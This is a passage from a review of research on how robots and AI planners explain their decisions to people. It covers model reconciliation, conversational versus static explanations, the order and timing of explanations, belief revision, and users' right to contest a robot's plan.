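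Their explanation evidently didn't correct these impressions. Model reconciliation is meant to give a person only what she needs to understand one decision, but the test covered four faults. The dialogue group probably did better largely because they received more of the answers. To find out whether the exchange itself helped, the researchers would have needed a third group that read everything in the dialogue as one continuous text.

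The paper doesn't say whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random. It also doesn't say how long each group took, so readers can't tell whether the better scores were worth the extra time. Participants also picked their questions from a menu. A person who has to think of her own questions may never ask about the battery, because she has no reason to suspect it. Vasileiou and colleagues accept that a single message may be enough when the task is simple or the user needs to understand a decision quickly.

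The more recent *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) gave its comparison group more help. Its 42 participants used charts that explained a predictive model. Some could also talk to an assistant based on a language model, while the others had static questions and answers.

| Measure | Conversation | Static questions and answers | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% | 0.63 |
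| Errors in the model identified correctly | 34% | 31% | 0.55 |
| Average error in participants' own predictions (lower is better) | 100.73 | 97.87 | 0.64 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The paper calls these findings preliminary, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from conversation. Based on its figures, the true difference in understanding could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9 percentage points in favour of static help and about 15 in favour of conversation. But the study would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the Roomie study. One explanation for the different results is that people benefit mainly from the information in a dialogue and can get much the same benefit by reading it.

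Other evidence is still limited. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) says the practical development of such systems is at an early stage, though it cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which conversational explanations improved people's productivity and sentence quality in scientific writing. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) asks whether people would take in the same facts more easily from a warm, cooperative agent than from an authoritative one. If they would, a study comparing a friendly chatbot with a plain list of facts would partly measure the effect of tone.

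Researchers may also have been measuring the wrong thing. A static page can give users more facts, but it can't detect when they have misunderstood. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that most evaluations of conversational systems measure whether users understand the underlying AI better, and that fewer measure whether users have misread an explanation or whether the conversation helped to find and correct the misreading.

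### Time, effort and wrong answers

Besides hearing the question, the commander has to stop what she is doing, think and reply while the robot waits. If this interruption burdens her as much as hearing one more item, a question counts as two items instead of one. Asking before a three-item message then reduces the expected burden only if the chance of a "yes" is above two thirds.

The robot can reduce the number of interruptions by saving its questions for the end. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version of the search in which the robot guesses what the person believes about each uncertain item until it finds an explanation that would work. It then asks her whether the guesses are right. If they are, it can send the explanation; otherwise, her answers narrow the search. This version also takes less computing time, though the explanation may not be the shortest.

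Wrong answers can do more harm than interruptions. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the commander will say yes to the robot's question, and that being asked burdens her as much as hearing one item of explanation. Asking first then reduces her expected burden from 3 items to 2.2. But she may say yes because she is busy, because she misheard the name of the path or because she doesn't want to seem uninformed. After a wrong yes, the robot says nothing more, and its plan still makes no sense to her. If that is as bad as hearing ten extra items, asking first is worse on average once more than about 13 per cent of her yeses are wrong.

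A mistaken "no" does less harm, because the robot only tells the person something she already knows. A question such as "Which way would you expect me to go?" is harder to answer without thinking, and her answer, a route, gives the robot more information than a "yes". The question also takes her longer to answer. If the robot needs to move before she can reply, a conformant explanation is safer.

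## Whether the person understands, accepts and can object

Suppose the robot's map is right and the robot also knows exactly what the commander believes. Without asking her anything, it can work out a message that would correct her map enough to make its plan the best one on it. But she still has to understand the words, see what follows from them and believe them, and the explanation can fail at any of these points.

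### Words the person doesn't share

A robot that learned from camera images may predict that a certain turn will end badly without having a concept the commander would recognise as the reason. It could point at something or give a demonstration, neither of which needs shared words. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan and colleagues note that pointing becomes unwieldy when the explanation covers a series of decisions, as when explaining why someone took an earlier flight. The commander also has to work out which part of what she sees matters.

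In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the user supplies the words for the explanation. The main example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character has to reach a key without touching a skull. The program plans for the character to jump over the skull, and a user asks why it doesn't walk left instead. The program can simulate that move and find that it fails, but it stores the game as pixels or memory values, which would mean nothing to her.

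The user therefore lists the concepts she thinks matter, such as being on a ladder, holding the key or having a skull to the left. The system learns to recognise each concept from examples of game states with and without it. To explain why an action failed, the system first lists every concept that was absent at the time. It then tries the same action in similar situations. Whenever the action works, the system crosses off any concept that was absent there too, because the action evidently doesn't require it.

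Suppose the character walked left into a skull when it wasn't on a ladder or holding the key. Walking left works elsewhere without the ladder or the key, so the only remaining possible requirement is that there be no skull on the left. The system tells the user that walking left requires this. If she suggests attacking the skull instead (a move the researchers added to the game), the system explains that an attack with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

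A concept can remain after this process by chance if it is present in every situation the system tries. The system therefore calculates the probability that the action requires the concept, and gives the explanation only if that probability is high enough.

Once the user has supplied her concepts, the system can translate its reasons into them without further help. But if it rules out every concept on her list, it can't express the reason and has to ask her for more. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing her the failed situation beside one where the action worked, and asking what is present only in the second. This helps if she knows the concept but forgot to list it. If she has never come across it, the system has to teach it to her, and they know of no general method for doing that.

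The robot can tell from an empty list that a word is missing, but it can't tell from one that it and the commander use the same word differently. Suppose the robot tells her that a passage is "clear", meaning wide enough to drive through, and she takes this to mean free of smoke. The robot will learn of the misunderstanding only if she says something or sends someone in without a mask.

### Having the facts but not the conclusion

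A commander who understands and believes every fact may still be unable to tell that the robot's plan is best. A robot that has to inspect ten rooms, for example, can visit them in 3,628,800 orders, so she could have a perfect map and all the travel times and still not know which order is quickest. Sreedharan and colleagues say that a comprehensible explanation must not require unreasonable powers of inference. Another machine might be able to use a proof of optimality that runs to gigabits, but a person could not.

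The robot can do some of the reasoning for her. She can easily check that the plan works by following it on her map. The robot can help her see why the plan is good by simplifying the problem, for example by treating each wing of the building as a single stop, or by comparing the plan with the alternatives she is most likely to think of. Neither method proves that the plan is best. If the robot only tells her that it has compared every order, she has to trust the result.

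When there are millions of alternatives, the robot may not guess which one she has in mind, but she can tell it. Her reply can also show where her reasoning went wrong, such as adding up the travel times incorrectly. The robot couldn't discover this mistake from M_H, because its plan is already optimal in her model and she just hasn't worked that out.

### The order in which she hears things

A message can also contain more than a person can absorb at once. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* assumes that people reconsider their plans after each new fact instead of waiting until the end. In its example of Amy's shopping trip, Monica leaves until last the most important fact, that the shops are closed for a holiday.

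The paper measures Amy's effort by how much the cost of her best plan changes with each fact. Her best plan at first is to go shopping, which has a cost of 5. Suppose neither trip's cost falls unless she has both the car and good weather.

| Order of the facts | Cost of Amy's best plan, from start to finish | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| car, weather, holiday | 5, 5, 1, 9 | 12 |
| holiday, car, weather | 5, 10, 10, 9 | 6 |

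Both orders end with a trip to the park at a cost of 9. In the first, shopping looks better and better until Monica rules it out. A *progressive explanation* puts the facts in the order with the smallest total change in the plan's cost. Two alternatives in the paper are to square each change, which penalises sudden jumps, and to count changes to the plan's steps instead of its cost.

In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak and colleagues tested whether people prefer certain orders of explanation. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk had to guide a trapped person out of an office building after an earthquake. They reported changes to the building, such as a fire blocking a door, one at a time in whatever order they chose. A program trained on 66 responses to predict these choices matched 23 of 27 further responses. Its predictions depended heavily on measures of how much the listener's plan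 would change at each step.

A second experiment tested whether giving warnings in a good order helps the listener. Participants had to find the fastest safe route through a damaged nuclear plant, where seven locations might be dangerous. The program first learned an order from 21 people who gave the warnings. New participants then received warnings in the learned order, in a random order or by distance from the starting point, and had four minutes to finish. They rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration.

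| Order of the warnings | Correct plans | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from people | 26 of 27 (96.3%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85.4%) | 52.5 |
| By distance | 8 of 12 (66.7%) | 58.4 |

The researchers report that the difference in workload was statistically significant, but they give no test for the number of correct plans. By Fisher's exact test, a difference as large as the one between the learned and random orders would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. They also discarded responses from 76 of the 163 people they recruited, because those people failed a check question or took more than four minutes. If a confusing order slowed people down, the table leaves out those it slowed most. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a good order makes explanations easier to follow than that it leads to better plans.

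### Explaining as the robot goes

The robot can also spread an explanation over the task. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of Mark, whose routine has to change because he has an early meeting, a broken car and no coffee beans. His voice assistant tells him about the beans when he is about to make coffee, and about the car when it is time to call a taxi.

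In an *online explanation*, the robot sends each part just before the step it explains, but a later part can undo an earlier one. The strictest of the paper's three versions chooses the parts so that everything the robot has done so far still makes sense. The second requires only the next action to make sense, on the assumption that busy people don't look back. The third requires the robot's steps so far to match the beginning of at least one plan that is optimal in the person's model.

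The researchers recruited 150 people to supervise a simulated Mars rover and mark each of its 30 actions as questionable or not. They added two random actions to the plan that participants were supposed to question. They also left some facts out of the instructions, such as the rover's limited storage and its need to calibrate the camera, so that some sensible actions would look odd without an explanation. Spatial puzzles kept the participants busy. Three groups received online explanations. A fourth received a minimally complete explanation at the start, and a fifth received such an explanation in parts at random times. After exclusions, 94 people remained.

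| When people heard the explanation | Accuracy | Actions questioned, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Online: all steps so far make sense | 0.858 | 5.25 |
| Online: next action makes sense | 0.852 | 5.33 |
| Online: steps fit some optimal plan | 0.872 | 4.94 |
| All at the start | 0.804 | 7.26 |
| Split up at random | 0.746 | 8.79 |

The online groups did significantly better on both measures and reported a lower workload. Splitting up the information can't be the whole reason, because people who received it at random times did worse than those who heard it all at once. The amount of information doesn't explain the result either. The explanation given at the start contained five items, and the first online version, with six, did nearly as well as the third, with only three.

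However, the researchers had excluded people who failed to identify the two random actions. If accuracy means the share of all 30 actions that people judged correctly, the averages imply that the remaining participants who received online explanations caught about 1.5 of the two. Those who heard everything at the start caught about 1.7, and those in the random-timing group about 1.6. Online explanations therefore seem to have reduced unnecessary objections without helping people notice real mistakes.

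Online explanation also works better for someone watching the robot than for someone who has to approve its plan. If the commander must agree to the whole route before the robot sets off, she needs the reasons in advance.

The robot chooses the order and timing of these explanations, so they remain one-way. If the commander is on the phone when a part arrives, she has to reply or signal for the robot to know it should wait. Kumar and Edan (2025), in *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI*, let the person control how much detail the robot gives. Their robot arm sorts cubes. When something goes wrong, it first reports only that an error has occurred, and the user can then ask what the error is or why it happened.

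Ten people tried the system. Five resolved the error with one version of the dialogue, and eight with another that answered "why" questions more fully. No group received the full answer at the start. One full answer was that the cube was outside the camera's view and the user should move it inside a marked square. This answer is short enough to send immediately, so the dialogue may only have delayed it.

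### When she doesn't believe the robot

A commander may understand everything the robot says and still think it is wrong. Suppose she is 95 per cent sure that a passage is open, because one of her teams reported it. The robot correctly tells her that it is closed, but she thinks the robot is right about such things 80 per cent of the time. Since she has no way of knowing that it is right this time, she should still be about 83 per cent sure that the passage is open.

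Repeating the message gives her no new evidence, but a photograph might. If she considers the photograph 99 per cent reliable, her confidence that the passage is open should fall from 83 to about 5 per cent. The robot can attach a photograph without waiting for a reply. But it will do so only if it expects her to doubt the message, and it may not know which evidence would persuade her. If she answers that her team walked through at noon, the robot can tell her that the ceiling came down at one.

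A commander's silence doesn't show that she believes the robot's explanation. She may have understood it, she may be relying on the robot's judgement without understanding it, or she may have decided that arguing is pointless. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people ask for fewer explanations from those they trust, even when they don't understand what those people are doing.

Even people who accept an explanation may not change their beliefs as the robot predicts. In an experiment described in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025), participants received an explanation for an inconsistency and decided which of their beliefs to keep, alter or discard. The researchers told them that the explanation came from a trustworthy source, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a source they doubt. Most still changed more beliefs than they needed to. *Human-Aware Belief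 Revision* (2024), which describes a very similar experiment, reports that people changed more than one belief on average.

Model reconciliation assumes that the person changes only the beliefs the robot tells her to change. A commander who hears that one passage has collapsed might instead decide that the whole wing is unsafe. That could be a reasonable precaution, but she will be puzzled when the robot later drives through that wing. The robot will have no reason to expect her confusion unless she has told it what she concluded.

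### Feeling sure and being right

People can become more confident about a robot without learning how it works, so the robot may not be able to rely on the commander's answer if it asks whether she understands. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) studied 31 nurses and nursing assistants who worked with a robot for five weeks in a rehabilitation unit. It patrolled patients' rooms and sent alerts to the staff's phones when it detected a fall, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open.

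The staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions about how the robot worked and what it would do, and rated how sure they were of each answer. The correct answers measured their *objective understanding*, and the ratings their *subjective understanding*. The average scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are for the 19 people who completed the questionnaire both before and after a tutorial.

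| | Sure of the answer, before and after | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Features the tutorial covered | 0.14, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.42 |
| Features it didn't cover | 0.16, 0.41 | 0.24, 0.30 |

The tutorial taught people about the features it covered. It also made them much more confident about the features it didn't cover, although their improvement on questions about those features was small enough to be due to chance.

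The gap between confidence and correct answers was wider among people who had used the robot's app for longer. People with more hours of use were more confident, both about features they could learn about (r = 0.62) and about features they had no way to learn about (r = 0.30). But they gave fewer correct answers about the second kind (r = −0.40), and correct answers about the first kind showed no significant trend (r = 0.10).

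These correlations come from 67 questionnaires, but many people completed several, so the results are less certain than if 67 people had each completed one. They also don't prove that using the robot made anyone's understanding worse. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that the robot worked in ways people wouldn't expect, and that nothing corrected their guesses about how it worked. For example, the robot inferred that a door was closed when it couldn't find a path into the room. A nurse who thinks it looks for a door handle may feel sure of her answer, but she won't expect a false alarm when a trolley blocks the doorway.

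When a person says "I see", she is reporting that she thinks she understands. The robot learns more if it asks her to predict, for example, what it will do if the south passage closes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that she has misunderstood an explanation. If everyone who understands says "I see", and so do 80 per cent of those who don't, hearing it lowers that chance only to about 8 per cent. Suppose instead that the robot asks her to choose its next move from five options. If people who understand answer correctly 95 per cent of the time and the others guess at random, a correct answer lowers the chance to about 2 per cent.

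### How much evidence is enough

In the psychology of conversation, *grounding* is the process of establishing that people have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, accept that understanding is never perfect. They say speakers and listeners instead try to reach the shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, had described the aim in much the same way. On this view, telling someone something requires both saying it and getting evidence that they have understood it.

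A speaker needs more evidence of being understood when more is at stake. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* gives the example of Don, who will want strong evidence that he and Michael understand each other if he hates being stood up. A nod from the commander may be enough when the robot explains a short detour that it will make by itself. But if she is about to send people through a passage because of what the robot has told her, the robot should ask her to name the passage.

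By a rough calculation, if there is an 8 per cent chance that the commander has misunderstood despite nodding, a check that would reveal the mistake is worthwhile when the misunderstanding would cause more than about 12 times as much trouble as the check. If a misunderstanding would cause almost no trouble, the robot may not even need the nod.

### What a short explanation leaves out

A person can understand and believe every word of an explanation and still be misled by what it omits. For example, after the Fetch robot's one-line explanation, the user still thinks the robot's torso height doesn't matter.

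Sreedharan and colleagues defend brevity by arguing that human explanations are selective too, and that social scientists consider selectivity a mark of a good explanation. A mechanic who explains why a car won't start doesn't list all the parts that work. But people also leave things out to mislead, and we blame them for it.

One test of an explanation is whether the listener would still think the robot's plan was the best one after hearing the rest of what the robot knows. A minimally complete explanation can fail this test, but a monotonic one always passes.

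Either kind of explanation can still leave out the plan's drawbacks. Suppose the robot knows that the ceiling of the south passage is cracked, and has accounted for that risk in its plan. The southern route is still the best because the others are blocked. To convince the commander, the robot only has to tell her about the blocked passages. The shortest explanation leaves out the crack because it counts against the plan. If she knew about the crack, she would agree that the southern route was best, but she might decide that the photograph wasn't worth risking the robot. The robot doesn't consider giving up the goal, because it only compares ways of reaching it.

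The robot can avoid this without needing a reply from the person if it always mentions serious risks. It can also offer more detail on request, as the hospital robot's app did with an "explain me more" button. But the commander may not ask for more unless she suspects there is more to know.

### A chance to object

If the robot is right about the building and about what the commander wants, her objection can't improve its plan. Whether she is still owed the chance to object is a separate question.

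Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people will see high-stakes decisions as fair only if they can contest them. They also hold that a system should act consistently with the reasons it gives. If it refuses someone a loan because she has no collateral, and she then produces some, it should reverse its decision. By this standard, a robot that lets the commander speak but would never change its plan hasn't given her a real chance to object.

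There are other reasons to let the commander object to the robot's decisions. Nobody can be certain in advance which decisions are right, so a rule that let her object only to the wrong ones would be impossible to apply. Courts hear appeals against correct verdicts for the same reason. The commander is also responsible for the operation. If she can't refuse the robot's route and it injures someone, she will have to answer for a decision she didn't make.

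The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. This would exclude most of a robot's route choices. The book describes the regulation too broadly, as providing a right to contestable explanations for every machine decision that affects people.

Urgency can outweigh the case for letting people object first. If a ceiling is about to fall, the robot should tell the people below to move, because they could be hurt while they discuss the warning. Low stakes can also outweigh it. Sreedharan and colleagues mention the view that explanations are largely unnecessary, since systems such as Facebook's make millions of recommendations and nobody asks for the reasons. Some people go further and argue that AI systems may become so much more intelligent than humans that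 explaining their obviously correct decisions would only hold them back. They are assuming the decisions are correct, which an objector would dispute.

The argument from low stakes is stronger for a single recommendation than for a system that makes millions. The book cites a report that Facebook asked users who had watched a video of a Black man whether they wanted to see more videos about primates. Users could object because they saw the question. If the system had added such videos to their feeds without asking, each person might have noticed only an odd recommendation.

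Urgency is a reason to postpone an objection, but not to refuse to hear it. Once everyone is out from under the ceiling, the commander can tell the robot that it should have sent them through the other door, and the robot can take her objection into account before the next evacuation.
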